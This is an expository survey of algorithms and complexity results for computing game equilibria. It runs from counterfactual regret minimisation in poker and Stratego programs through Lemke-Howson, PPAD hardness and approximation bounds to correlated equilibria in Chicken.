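In the second iteration player 1 therefore always bets with the 1. But player 2 has also updated and now always calls with a 2 or a 3, so the bluff loses 2 chips, whereas passing and then folding would have lost only 1. The total for passing rises by 1/3 to 5/24, while the total for betting stays at 3/24, so in the third iteration player 1 bluffs with probability 3/8.

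The second iteration also shows why step 1 leaves out the player's own choices. Player 1 now bets with every card, so play never reaches the situation where player 1 has passed and player 2 has bet. CFR still updates player 1's strategy there, because player 1 could have got there by passing. Otherwise that part of the strategy would stop changing, and passing might look worse than it is.

Zinkevich and colleagues proved that a player's regret over the whole game is at most the sum of the positive counterfactual regrets at the separate information sets. These all shrink towards zero, so by the averaging argument the average strategies approach an equilibrium. The average at each information set gives more weight to iterations in which the player was more likely to reach it. In every equilibrium of Kuhn poker, player 1 loses an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand. Player 1 bluffs with the 1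 at some fixed rate between 0 and 1/3 and bets with the 3 three times as often. Player 2 bluffs with the 1 after a pass a third of the time, and calls a bet with the 2 a third of the time.

### Making the game smaller, and solving it again during play

CFR stores a few numbers per information set and action, which took too much memory for real poker in 2007. Researchers usually dealt with this by abstraction, solving a smaller game that treats similar situations as one. Zinkevich and colleagues sorted the hands in each of the four betting rounds into ten equal groups by a measure of strength that gave a bonus to hands with uncertain prospects. This cut limit hold'em from 3.19 × 10¹⁴ information sets to 5.73 × 10⁷. They also dealt random cards at each iteration instead of going through every deal, so each iteration touched only 18,496 states. Two billion iterations took less than 14 days on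 four processors.

Within the abstract game, the resulting strategy lost 2.2 thousandths of a small bet per hand to its worst-case opponent, compared with 750 for a player who always folds. But opponents in the real game don't have to respect the groups, so this figure doesn't limit how much they could win. Abstraction is also circular, as Brown, Lerer and colleagues point out in *Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, because knowing which situations are safe to merge requires already knowing the equilibrium. They replaced the tables and groups with neural networks that estimate the regrets in the full game.

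Programs can also compute a more precise strategy during play, once they know which part of the game they are in. A chess program can analyse the current position and ignore the rest of the game, but a poker program can't. In Kuhn poker, whether player 2 should call with the 2 depends on how often player 1 bets with the 1 and with the 3, which are choices made at other information sets. If player 2 solved only the situation after a bet, assuming that player 1's betting habits were fixed, player 1 could change those habits to exploit the solution. So poker programs that solve again during play also keep track of what the opponent could have earned by playing differently earlier, and look for a strategy that does not make those alternatives more attractive. These methods need more computation when there is more hidden information. Texas hold'em has relatively little, with only 1,326 possible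 private hands.

### Growing a set of strategies

Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) avoid listing all the strategies of a large game by building up a small collection of them. *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (Li, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop that computes a mixture over the strategies collected so far, finds a best response to that mixture, and adds that response to the collection. In large games, PSRO finds the best response with reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error from rewards.

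In rock-paper-scissors, if the collection starts with rock, the first strategy added is paper. The equilibrium of the game with only rock and paper is to play paper, so scissors is added next. With all three, the equilibrium is to play each with equal probability, and the loop stops because no strategy beats that mix. In a bigger game, the hope is that the loop needs only a small part of the possible strategies. DeepMind's AlphaStar used a related method, a league of competing agents, to reach the top rank of the video game StarCraft II in 2019.

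### From Cepheus to Ataraxos

Every leading poker program in the seven years before Brown and colleagues' 2019 paper used the table-based form of CFR. In January 2015 Michael Bowling and colleagues at the University of Alberta announced Cepheus, which plays two-player limit hold'em without grouping cards. Its strategy took 4,800 processors 68 days to compute with a variant called CFR+, which resets negative totals to zero. In the kick example, the keeper's total for left sank to −0.45 and took two rounds to recover after the kicker began always shooting left. Under CFR+ a neglected action can be played again at once. A perfect opponent would win about a thousandth of a big blind (the larger of the two compulsory bets) per hand from Cepheus. The team called the game essentially solved, meaning that a lifetime of play would not be enough to tell the strategy from an exact equilibrium.

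No-limit hold'em is vastly larger because players choose their bet sizes. In January 2017 Libratus, by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm, played 120,000 hands against four leading professionals and won by an average of 0.147 big blinds per hand. It ran CFR on an abstraction of the game, computed a finer solution for the rest of the hand in later betting rounds, and filled in parts of the tree overnight where the abstraction had been too coarse (Nebel and Mattmüller, *Game Theory*, lecture slides). Computing the strategies took 25 million processor-core hours. Brown and Sandholm's next program, Pluribus, beat professionals at six-player no-limit hold'em in 2019, winning an average of 0.048 big blinds per hand over 10,000 hands. Computing its main strategy cost about $144 at cloud prices.

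Stratego, a board game in which each player hides the identity of 40 pieces, has more than 10³³ possible arrangements, too many for the search methods used in poker. DeepMind therefore trained the neural network of DeepNash (2022) by regularised self-play, with almost no search. DeepNash won 84% of its games against expert players on an online platform and ranked among the top three there, but it did not reach the level of the best humans.

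Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues report in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025) that their program Ataraxos beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player in history, with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss. Training it cost a few thousand dollars, about 1/500 of the cost of training DeepNash.

Ataraxos also learns by regularised self-play. The penalty for straying from random moves and the size of the updates both start large and shrink during training. Relaxing the penalty too quickly made the program predictable and often easy to exploit. During play, a second network generates possible arrangements of the hidden pieces from what the program has observed. Ataraxos plays out its candidate moves under many of these arrangements, then makes one more self-play update for the current decision only. Each move takes about 1.3 seconds on average. The same method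 produced the first program to outperform top players at Barrage, a faster form of Stratego with eight pieces a side.

A simpler approach was enough for Generals.io, an online strategy game in which players see only part of the map. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network for seven days on four graphics processors, with only wins and losses as the reward. The network beat the two strongest humans 189–67 and 32–18. A running average of its parameters played better than the latest parameters.

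Language models now design solvers too. Li, Schultz and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro repeatedly rewrite the code of CFR+, keeping the versions that came closest to equilibrium after 1,000 iterations on four small games. The winning algorithm ranked first on 15 of the study's 18 games and in the top three on the rest. Fourteen of the 18 were not used in the search. Some of the winner's complexity was tuned to the four training games. The researchers reduced the algorithm to three ideas: predicting the next regrets, forgetting negative regrets almost at once, and leaving the first 500 iterations out of the average. The simplified version ended about six times further from equilibrium than the full one on the typical training game, but about a quarter closer on the typical new game.

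### How far from equilibrium

Exploitability measures how much an ideal opponent could gain against a strategy. After the eight rounds of the kick game, the kicker's average strategy has an exploitability of 0.05, because a keeper who knew it could hold the score to 0.75 instead of 0.8. The exploitability of the keeper's average strategy is 0.00625. Papers differ in whether they report one player's exploitability, the sum for both players or the average, so their figures may not be comparable.

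Computing a strategy's exploitability exactly means finding a best response to it, which ordinarily requires a pass through the whole game tree. Johanson, Waugh and colleagues (2011), in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, found a way to avoid much of that work, which made it possible to measure the exploitability of strategies in full limit hold'em. Li and Huang's method monitors a solver's progress with far fewer best-response passes. It uses the growth of the regrets from one round to the next, which closely tracks the distance from equilibrium in two small poker games.

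Computing a program's exact exploitability is infeasible in Stratego. A researcher can train an opponent to attack a fixed program, but the opponent's winnings give only a lower bound on the program's exploitability. Match results are weaker evidence, because humans may miss a weakness. Niemeijer had a fair chance to find one, with three weeks, 20 games, a cash bonus for each win, and an opponent that he knew would not adapt. But in 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an attacker that beat KataGo, a superhuman Go program, in more than 97% of games, although the attacker lost to amateurs. Superhuman results therefore don't establish that a program is close to equilibrium.

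### With three or more players

Nearly all of these guarantees need exactly two players. With three, the game no longer has a single value, and if the players choose strategies from different equilibria, the combination may not be an equilibrium. An equilibrium strategy is also no longer safe, because a player who follows one can still lose more when another player changes strategy. In three-player Kuhn poker, one known family of equilibria lets the second player move winnings between the other two by changing strategy. The second player loses 1/48 of a chip per hand either way, and all three players remain in equilibrium.

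The averaging argument fails too. Suppose two opponents both choose A in odd rounds and both choose B in even rounds. Each one's average strategy is an even mix of A and B, but opponents playing those mixes independently would mismatch half the time, whereas the actual opponents always matched. A reply that did well against the actual play may therefore do badly against the averages. Pluribus won without any such guarantee, which is good evidence about six-player poker but little evidence about other games.

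Requiring the payoffs to sum to zero does not make a game easier to solve once there is a third player. Any two-player game can be turned into a three-player zero-sum game by adding a player who makes no decisions and receives whatever payoff brings the total to zero. An efficient method for three-player zero-sum games would therefore also solve every two-player general-sum game.

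## General-sum games: finding a Nash equilibrium exactly and approximately

Linear programming solves two-player zero-sum games by planning for the worst case. This approach can work poorly in a general-sum game because the other player isn't necessarily trying to cause harm. In the stag hunt, a hunter who plans for the worst always hunts the hare, even with a partner who is certain to hunt the stag. An analyst therefore has to find both players' strategies together.

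### Trying every support

The support of a mixed strategy is the set of actions that it uses with positive probability. By Nash's test, all the actions in a player's support must earn the same expected payoff, and no other action may earn more. In a two-player game these conditions are linear in the opponent's probabilities, so for any given pair of supports, a linear program either finds equilibrium probabilities or shows that there are none. In the stag hunt each hunter has three possible supports (stag, hare or both), which makes nine pairs, three of which give equilibria.

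Support enumeration tries every pair of supports. Most games are non-degenerate, meaning that no strategy with k actions in its support has more than k pure best responses. In every equilibrium of such a game, both players use the same number of actions, so the search can skip pairs of unequal size. That still leaves 184,755 pairs when each player has 10 actions and about 1.4 × 10¹¹ when each has 20.

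The order in which supports are searched can matter more than the total number of them. In 2004 Ryan Porter, Eugene Nudelman and Yoav Shoham tried small supports of equal size first, and on many standard families of test games this simple search was faster than the more sophisticated method described next. It does badly on games whose equilibria all have large supports that are hard to guess.

### Following a path

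Carlton Lemke and Joseph Howson published the classic algorithm for two-player games in 1964. By Nash's test, a pair of strategies is an equilibrium exactly when every action is either unused or a best response. Lemke and Howson's method exempts one action from this condition and moves through pairs of strategies at which all the others meet it. It starts from an artificial point where every action is unused.

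The penalty kick doesn't need this method, but its numbers are familiar. Suppose the exempt action is the kicker's shot to the left.

| Step | What changes | What ends the step | Kicker's chance of left | Keeper's chance of left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Kicker starts shooting left | Diving left becomes the keeper's best response | 1 | – |
| 2 | Keeper starts diving left | Shooting right becomes the kicker's best response | 1 | 1 |
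| 3 | Kicker mixes in shots to the right | Diving right becomes as good as diving left | 1/2 | 1 |
| 4 | Keeper mixes in dives to the right | Shooting left becomes as good as shooting right | 1/2 | 1/3 |

After each of the first three steps, one action is consistent both because it is unused and because it is a best response. The next step drops the older reason, which here is that the action is unused, so the player starts to use it. In longer runs, a step can also end when an action's probability falls to zero, and in the next step that action must stop being a best response. After step 4 the exempt action is also consistent, so the pair of strategies is the equilibrium.

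In a non-degenerate game, the next step is always determined, so the path can't branch or revisit a point. Because steps can end at only finitely many points, the path must stop, and it can only stop at an equilibrium.

In the stag hunt, exempting the first hunter's stag leads in two steps to the equilibrium where both hunt the stag, and exempting the hare leads to the one where both hunt the hare. No choice of exempt action leads from the artificial start to the mixed equilibrium. The path from the mixed equilibrium leads to the hare equilibrium when the first hunter's stag is exempt. For each exempt action, the paths pair up all the equilibria and the artificial start, so a non-degenerate game has an odd number of equilibria.

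*Finding a Positive Index Nash Equilibrium is PPADS-Complete* (Kontogiannis, Panageas and colleagues, 2026) studies a sign, +1 or −1, assigned to each equilibrium. The artificial start has the sign −1, and the two ends of every path have opposite signs, so in the stag hunt the two pure equilibria have the sign +1 and the mixed one has −1. The sign matters for prediction because, under a broad class of learning processes, an isolated equilibrium can attract nearby play only if its sign is +1.

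In 2006 Rahul Savani and Bernhard von Stengel constructed games in which the path's length grows exponentially with the number of actions, whichever action the analyst exempts. Support enumeration solves the simplest of these games at once, because in the only equilibrium both players use all their actions. They therefore also built versions in which one player has more actions than the other and the right support is also hard to guess.

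### Why finding an equilibrium is not NP-hard

Computer scientists usually show that a problem is hard by proving it NP-hard. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions whose "yes" answers have short proofs that a computer can check quickly. A standard example is 3-SAT, which asks whether some choice of true or false for n variables satisfies a list of conditions, each of the form "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". A choice that satisfies them all is the proof. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP.

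NP-completeness doesn't fit the problem of finding a Nash equilibrium because every finite game has one. Nimrod Megiddo and Christos Papadimitriou gave a sharper argument in 1991. Suppose every 3-SAT formula could be efficiently translated into a two-player game so that any equilibrium of the game revealed whether the formula had a solution. For a formula without a solution, the equilibrium would be a short, easily checked proof that none exists. Most complexity theorists believe that such proofs don't exist in general.

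Small extra requirements can make the problem NP-hard. In 1989 Itzhak Gilboa and Eitan Zemel showed that it is NP-hard to decide whether a game has more than one equilibrium, or one that gives the players at least a given payoff. A later construction by Conitzer and Sandholm turns a Boolean formula into a game resembling the stag hunt. Each player has a safe action, like hunting hare, and both choosing it is an equilibrium. They can do better only by naming truth values that are consistent with each other and with the formula, so a better equilibrium exists exactly when the formula has a solution.

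### PPAD and the end of the line

In 1994 Papadimitriou defined PPAD, a class that does fit. Its central problem, End-of-Line, uses a network whose nodes are the 2ⁿ strings of n bits. One small circuit computes a next node for each node, and another computes a previous node. An arrow runs from u to v if the first circuit turns u into v and the second turns v back into u. Each node then has at most one arrow in and one arrow out, so the network consists of separate paths and cycles. The all-zeros node starts a path, and the task is to find any other node where a path starts or ends.

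Such a node must exist because a path with a start must also have an end. Following the arrows will find it, but there are about 10³⁰ nodes when n = 100, and the circuits give no obvious shortcut. A search problem belongs to PPAD if it can be translated into End-of-Line, and is PPAD-complete if End-of-Line can also be translated into it. A fast method for one PPAD-complete problem would give fast methods for all of them.

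Lemke and Howson's paths form this kind of network, so finding an equilibrium of a two-player game belongs to PPAD. Kontogiannis and colleagues prove that requiring the equilibrium to have sign +1 turns the problem into the version of End-of-Line that accepts only the end of a path, not another start. This version is at least as hard as ordinary End-of-Line, but whether it is strictly harder is unknown.

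### From Nash to Brouwer and back

Another way to show that the problem is in PPAD also works for more players. Nash's proof showed that the equilibria of a game are the fixed points of a continuous adjustment of the players' strategies. Suppose for simplicity that the space of strategies is a triangle, whose points are three probabilities that sum to 1. We can search for a fixed point by cutting the triangle into tiny triangles and colouring each corner by one of the probabilities that the adjustment lowers there. In a tiny triangle with all three colours, each probability falls at some corner. The corners are close together, so by continuity no probability can rise by much anywhere in the tiny triangle. Since the three still sum to 1, none can fall by much either, so the adjustment barely moves these points.

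To find such a triangle, we treat every side whose ends have colours 1 and 2 as a door. A tiny triangle with a door has either exactly one other door or a corner of colour 3. A walk that enters through a door on the outer edge therefore has at most one way to continue at each step, and it ends either at a triangle with three colours or back at the outer edge. The outer edge has an odd number of doors, so at least one walk must end inside. This is End-of-Line again, with tiny triangles as nodes.

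The reverse translation, from End-of-Line to games, proves that equilibria are hard to find. The first step is to draw the network in a square and define a function whose fixed points are at the ends of the network's paths. In Kontogiannis and colleagues' version, every path is a staircase on a fine grid. The function pushes points on a path upwards, points just to the left of a path rightwards, and all other points down and to the left. Between grid points, it blends these pushes. The pushes cancel only where all three kinds of point meet, which happens only at the ends of paths.

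In the second step, Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Papadimitriou compute this function with a game. The game has many players, who each choose 0 or 1, and each player's probability of choosing 1 represents a number. To make player v's number equal player u's in equilibrium, they add a player w. Player w earns 1 if it chooses 0 and u chooses 1, or if it chooses 1 and v chooses 1. Player v earns 1 if it chooses differently from w.

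- If v's number were lower than u's, w would choose 0 and v would always choose 1. Player v's number would then be 1, which is not lower.
- If v's number were higher than u's, w would choose 1 and v would always choose 0. Player v's number would then be 0, which is not higher.

So the two numbers are equal in every equilibrium. If w earns only 0.5 for choosing 0 when u chooses 1, v's number is half of u's. If w earns 1 for each of two players u and u′ who choose 1, v's number is their sum, capped at 1. Other gadgets subtract and compare. Connecting the gadgets so that the function's output feeds back in as its input produces a game whose equilibria encode the function's fixed points, and hence the ends of the lines.

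The last step reduces the number of players. In the gadget above, w interacts only with u and v, and they interact only with w, so two big players can represent all the small ones. One chooses a number-holder and an action for it, and the other does the same for the players like w. The big players also play a high-stakes side game, in which one tries to guess which small player the other has chosen and the other tries to avoid being guessed. This forces each to choose among its small players with almost equal probability. Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou proved the result for four players in 2005. Within months Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng proved it for two, which surprised researchers who had expected two-player games to be easier.

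Chen, Deng and Shang-Hua Teng then extended the result to approximate equilibria, but only for very small errors. If each big player has m clients, it acts for a given client with probability about 1/m, and the other big player acts for a given neighbour of that client with probability about 1/m. A client's mistake therefore lowers the big player's payoff by only about 1/m², and an ε larger than that allows every client to play badly. So the argument proves PPAD-completeness when ε shrinks as a power of the game's size, but it doesn't cover an ε of 0.01 in every game.

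### Approximating by sampling

For a fixed ε, an analyst can find an ε-approximate equilibrium in much less than exponential time. Richard Lipton, Evangelos Markakis and Aranyak Mehta showed in 2003 that every two-player game has such an equilibrium in which each player uses few actions. To prove this, they take an exact equilibrium, draw k actions at random from each player's strategy, and replace each strategy with the frequencies of the actions in its sample.

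Suppose each player has N actions, payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and each player chooses uniformly from k actions sampled independently, with repeats, from their strategy in an exact equilibrium. By Hoeffding's inequality, the average payoff of a given action against the opponent's sample differs from its expected payoff in the exact equilibrium by more than ε/2 with probability at most 2e^(−kε²/2). There are 2N actions in all, so the chance that any of them is off by more than ε/2 is at most 4N·e^(−kε²/2). This is below 1 once k exceeds 2 ln(4N)/ε², so some pair of samples keeps every action's error within ε/2. Every sampled action was a best response in the exact equilibrium. With these samples, its payoff is at most ε/2 below the player's equilibrium payoff, and the payoff of any other action is at most ε/2 above it, so no player can gain more than ε by switching.

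With a million actions each and ε = 0.1, the formula gives 3,041 draws. With a million times as many actions, it gives fewer than twice as many. The analyst can't sample from the exact equilibrium without knowing it, but can try every possible pair of samples, since checking the regrets of a pair is quick. There are at most N^(2k) pairs, so the search takes time N^(O(log N/ε²)). This growth is quasi-polynomial, meaning faster than any fixed power of N but much slower than exponential. The search is still hopeless in practice, since a million actions each and ε = 0.1 give around 10³⁶⁰⁰⁰ pairs.

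### A half in three steps

Daskalakis, Mehta and Papadimitriou found a much faster method with a weaker guarantee in 2006.

1. Pick any action x for the row player.
2. Let y be the column player's best response to x.
3. Let x′ be the row player's best response to y.

Let x be any strategy for the row player, y a best response to x, and x′ a best response to y. If the column player plays y and the row player plays x half the time and x′ the other half, the result is a 0.5-approximate equilibrium of any two-player game with payoffs between 0 and 1. The row player's regret is 0 when playing x′ and at most 1 when playing x, so it averages at most 0.5. A deviation by the column player cannot gain against x and gains at most 1 against x′, so it gains at most 0.5 against the mix.

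In the penalty kick, suppose x is shooting left. Then y is diving left and x′ is shooting right. The kicker mixes evenly between left and right and scores 0.8 on average against a keeper who always dives left, but could score 1.0 by always shooting right. The kicker's regret is therefore 0.2, and the keeper's is 0.

No method that always uses such small supports can guarantee much less than 0.5. Tomás Feder, Hamid Nazerzadeh and Amin Saberi showed this in 2007 with games in which the two payoffs always add up to 1, so one player earns at most one half. If the opponent uses far fewer than log N actions, that player can switch to an action that beats all of them and earn almost 1.

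### From 0.5 to 0.30954

The table shows the error that polynomial-time methods guarantee in two-player games. Most of the guarantees below 0.5 include an extra error that the analyst can make as small as desired, though a smaller error takes longer to compute.

| Year | Guarantee | Method |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 0.75 | Each player mixes evenly between two actions, chosen so that they sometimes reach each player's best outcome |
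| 2006 | 0.5 | The three steps above |
| 2007 | 0.382 | Search over small samples, then linear programs |
| 2007 | 0.364 | Solve the zero-sum game made from the difference of the payoffs, then adjust |
| 2007 | 0.3393 | Descent on regret |
| 2022 | 1/3 | The same descent, with an extra best response afterwards |
| 2026 | 0.30954 | The same descent, with new linear programs afterwards |

Haralampos Tsaknakis and Paul Spirakis introduced a descent method that reduces the larger of the two players' regrets, which is zero exactly when their strategies form an equilibrium. From any starting pair of strategies, a linear program finds the small change to both that lowers this regret fastest. The method makes that change and repeats until no small change lowers it further.

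The function that the descent minimizes is convex in either player's strategy when the other's is fixed, but not in both together. The descent can therefore get stuck at a pair of strategies where any small change that lowers one player's regret raises the other's, and the regrets there can be large. As in the zero-sum case, the last linear program has a dual, whose solution supplies a second strategy for each player. Tsaknakis and Spirakis showed that either the stuck pair or some combination of it with the second pair has a regret of at most about 0.3393. Fifteen years later, Argyrios Deligkas, Michail Fasoulakis and Markakis lowered this bound to 1/3. For each method, there are games on which it does no better than its guarantee, so a better analysis of the same method could not lower its bound.

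*A Simple Algorithm Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria* (Li and Li, 2026) keeps the descent and changes what comes after it. The new part uses an operation that fixes one player's strategy and solves a linear program to choose the other player's strategy so that the larger of the two regrets is as small as possible. The program's dual also gives a new strategy for the player whose strategy was fixed. The algorithm applies this operation to both of the second strategies from the descent, and then to both of the new ones, which gives four candidate pairs. In a fifth pair, each player mixes the stuck strategy with the second one, at the rates that give the smallest regret. The algorithm returns the best of the five pairs.

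The proof assumes that all five candidates have regret above r. Each linear program guarantees certain inequalities between payoffs, and several of these inequalities share payoffs. Together they form a fixed list of inequalities in a few unknowns, however large the game is, and the list has no solution once r exceeds about 0.30954.

OpenAI's Codex, a coding agent, proposed and refined the algorithm and developed the proof of its guarantee. It used LegoNE, a framework Li and Li had built with colleagues. LegoNE describes an algorithm as a sequence of standard operations, each with its inequalities, so a computer can work out a guarantee for any new sequence, which gives a language model quick feedback on its ideas. LegoNE had already lowered the guarantee for three players from 0.6 to 0.5. Li and Li began the project after an email about a preprint by Davit Gondauri, which improved on 1/3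 by 7.5 × 10⁻⁴⁵.

The guarantees get worse with more players. A standard extension turns an error guarantee of α for k players into one of 1/(2 − α) for k + 1 players, so 0.5 for three players gives 2/3 for four and 3/4 for five. As players are added, the error bound approaches 1, which is no guarantee at all.

### How small an error is out of reach

Finding a 0.01-approximate equilibrium of a two-player game is probably not PPAD-complete, because the sampling search would then solve every problem in PPAD in quasi-polynomial time, which few researchers expect to be possible. A lower bound on the time for a fixed error therefore needs an assumption about how long it takes to solve End-of-Line.

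Yakov Babichenko, Papadimitriou and Aviad Rubinstein proposed one, known as the exponential time hypothesis for PPAD, or PPAD-ETH. It says that solving End-of-Line takes time 2^(n/polylog n), where n is the total length of the two circuits' descriptions and polylog n is some fixed power of log n. If it holds, no algorithm is much faster than exhaustive search.

They also found a way around the dilution that weakens hardness in two-player games. Each action of a big player specifies a block of about √m clients and a move for each of them. Two random blocks of this size contain a few pairs of interacting clients on average, so mistakes reduce the payoff by a constant amount instead of 1/m². This makes the game much larger, with N about 2^√m. Since m is then about (log N)², a running time of 2^m for the small players' game corresponds to N^(log N) for the big one, which matches the running time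 of the sampling search.

A fixed average regret still allows a small fraction of the blocks to play badly, so the small players' game must stay hard to solve even when some of its players don't best-respond. Babichenko, Papadimitriou and Rubinstein had to assume this hardness, which is the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture. Rubinstein's *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria* (2016) needs only PPAD-ETH to show that, for some fixed ε, finding an ε-approximate equilibrium takes time N^(log^(1−o(1)) N). The sampling search is therefore essentially the best possible for that ε. Rubinstein's ε is tiny, and nobody knows where between it and 0.30954 the problem stops being solvable in polynomial time.

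The sampling search also slows down as ε shrinks, because of the ε² in its exponent. *The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games* (Golowich, 2026) shows that this slowdown is unavoidable. With equal blocks of k clients, payoffs shrink to about k²/m, which has to be at least ε. Since log N is about k, the resulting lower bound is only N^(log N/ε). Golowich instead gives one big player a few large blocks and the other many small blocks of t clients each, so that any two blocks contain a few interacting pairs. Listing every combination of moves for a large block would take far too many actions, but a selection of about 2^t of them can reproduce any mixture of moves on a reduced scale of about t/√m. Setting that scale equal to ε makes m about (log N)²/ε², and the bound becomes N^(log N/ε²), up to small corrections in the exponent. GPT-5.6 generated these results.

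With more than two players, finding an approximate equilibrium can be hard even when much larger errors are allowed. *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that for any fixed ε below 1, even 0.99, there is a number of players at which finding an ε-approximate equilibrium requires quasi-polynomial time under PPAD-ETH. For ε = 0.99 that number must exceed 100, because an older algorithm efficiently finds a (1 − 1/k)-approximate equilibrium for k players.

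Their proof starts with a game whose equilibria are hard to approximate to within a small error, and builds a game for many players around it. Each player submits a list of t proposals, where a proposal names one action for every player of the original game. In each of t rounds, a filter scores the current proposals by how well their actions would do against the mixture of all the proposals still in play. It then cuts the total weight of the lists by a fixed proportion, taking the weight from low scorers. A player earns 1 if their list never loses weight, and 0 otherwise, so after many rounds few players can have earned 1. But if in every round a good share of the proposals scored clearly below the best one, a list with the best proposal for each round would almost certainly have kept its full weight, and every player would have a regret close to 1 for not submitting it. So if regrets are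 at most ε, in some round nearly all the weight was on proposals that scored close to the best, and the mixture in that round gives an approximate equilibrium of the original game. Deng and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol to help find and simplify this proof.

PPAD-ETH also implies a sharp threshold for the error in anonymous games, where payoffs depend only on how many others choose each action, as with commuters choosing among routes. For a fixed number of actions, fast algorithms can find approximate equilibria when the error shrinks more slowly than 1/n, where n is the number of players. Liu (2026), in *On the Limits of Anonymity in Equilibrium Computation*, proves that under PPAD-ETH an error of 1/n requires quasi-polynomial time with three actions.

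### After the exponential time hypothesis

PPAD-ETH is named after the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) of 1999, the conjecture that 3-SAT with n variables takes time at least 2^(cn) for some constant c above zero. Hundreds of lower bounds depended on it. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each published a proof that the hypothesis is false. Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents an algorithm that an internal Claude model discovered, with a formal proof in Lean. The algorithm also counts the solutions.

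The saving is small. According to *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026), the running time is 2^(O(n log log n/√log n)), and algorithms of this type don't overtake the older ones on general formulas until there are about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables. The new method divides n in the exponent by somewhat less than √log n, while the 2^(n/polylog n) bound in PPAD-ETH already allows for division by any fixed power of log n. Deng and colleagues point out that the new algorithms therefore don't contradict PPAD-ETH.

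A larger saving, such as an algorithm that solved 3-SAT in time 2^(n^0.99), would refute PPAD-ETH too, because a formula can describe an End-of-Line problem without being much longer than the two circuits. The assumption that no such algorithm exists is called Weak ETH. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) still consider it plausible, and prove in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* that it is equivalent to a hypothesis from 1990. PPAD-ETH is a stronger assumption than Weak ETH and concerns a problem that has been studied far less than 3-SAT, so the refutation of ETH is a reason to be less confident in PPAD-ETH.

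### The PCP-for-PPAD theorem

The conjecture that Babichenko, Papadimitriou and Rubinstein assumed is now a theorem. Its name comes from probabilistically checkable proofs (PCPs), which are written so that any false proof has mistakes nearly everywhere and a few random checks will expose it. *Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria* (2026) states the conjecture in terms of generalized circuits, networks of gates like the gadgets above. Each gate holds a number between 0 and 1 that must be within a tolerance τ of a value set by other gates, such as the sum of two of them, and the gates may form loops. Finding numbers that satisfy every gate was already known to be PPAD-complete for small fixed tolerances. The conjecture is that the problem stays PPAD-hard when the solver may violate some fixed fraction of the gates.

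The fraction can't be large. For particular versions of the problem, *Tight Inapproximability for Generalized Circuits* (2026) gives explicit fractions above which a polynomial-time algorithm exists. The algorithm ignores a few gates so that the remaining loops are all small.

OpenAI proved the conjecture in a preprint dated 25 September 2026. Deng and colleagues note that its reduction is quasilinear, so the circuit it produces is longer than the original End-of-Line problem by only a polylogarithmic factor. If the reduction squared the length, a problem that takes time 2^n would become a circuit of size m = n² that might take only 2^√m. A quasilinear reduction loses only logarithmic factors, which do not matter under PPAD-ETH. Golowich's lower bound, which assumed both PCP for PPAD and PPAD-ETH, therefore now needs only PPAD-ETH.

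Other hardness results no longer need an extra assumption. Babichenko, Papadimitriou and Rubinstein asked how hard it is to find strategies that leave most players with little regret. This is now known to be PPAD-hard in networks where each player has two actions and interacts with three others.

Several results concern markets, where an equilibrium is a set of prices at which demand matches supply. Deligkas, Hollender and colleagues (2026) study buyers with fixed budgets, for whom the value of an extra unit of a good falls in steps as they get more of it. Even when all budgets are equal, it is PPAD-hard to find prices at which every buyer gets within some fixed margin of the best bundle they can afford. *Hardness of Approximate Hylland-Zeckhauser Equilibria* (2026) studies a scheme for assigning things like dormitory rooms, in which people spend equal amounts of play money on chances of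 getting each room. Panageas, Shein and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Tractability Frontier of Hylland–Zeckhauser Models*, prove that finding an equilibrium of this scheme to within a fixed error is hard even when everybody rates every room 0, 1 or one value in between. With only two ratings per person, a fast exact algorithm exists.

In two-player games, the sampling search still finds an approximate equilibrium in quasi-polynomial time for any fixed error, so the theorem doesn't show that this problem is PPAD-hard. The argument that it is hard still assumes PPAD-ETH.

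## Correlated equilibria and players who learn

A Nash equilibrium is hard to compute partly because each player must randomise independently of the others. In 1974 Robert Aumann proposed the correlated equilibrium, which drops this requirement and lets players act on related signals, as drivers do at a traffic light. These equilibria are often easier to find, and some give every player a higher payoff.

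### A mediator at the junction

In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards the same junction, and each can stop or go. Driver 1's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Driver 2 stops | Driver 2 goes |
|---|---|---|
| Driver 1 stops | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| Driver 1 goes | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

The game has two Nash equilibria in which one driver goes and the other stops, and a third that is mixed. If the other driver stops with probability s, stopping earns 2 + 4s and going earns 7s, and these are equal at s = 2/3. In the mixed equilibrium, each driver therefore stops with probability 2/3 and expects a payoff of 14/3, about 4.67, and they crash one time in nine.

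Suppose a mediator picks one of the three outcomes without a crash, each with probability 1/3, and privately tells each driver only their own part. A driver told to go knows that the other will stop, so going earns 7 and stopping would earn 6. A driver told to stop knows that the other is equally likely to stop or go, so stopping earns 4 on average and going would earn 3.5. Both drivers therefore obey, and each earns 5 on average.

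The mediator can do better by having both drivers stop more often. Let p be the probability that both stop, with the remaining probability split equally between the two outcomes in which only one driver goes. A driver told to stop would gain 1 by going if the other stops, but lose 2 if the other goes. Obeying is therefore best as long as p is at most 2 × (1 − p)/2, which means p ≤ 1/2. At p = 1/2 each driver's expected payoff is 5.25, the most that a mediator who treats the drivers alike can achieve.

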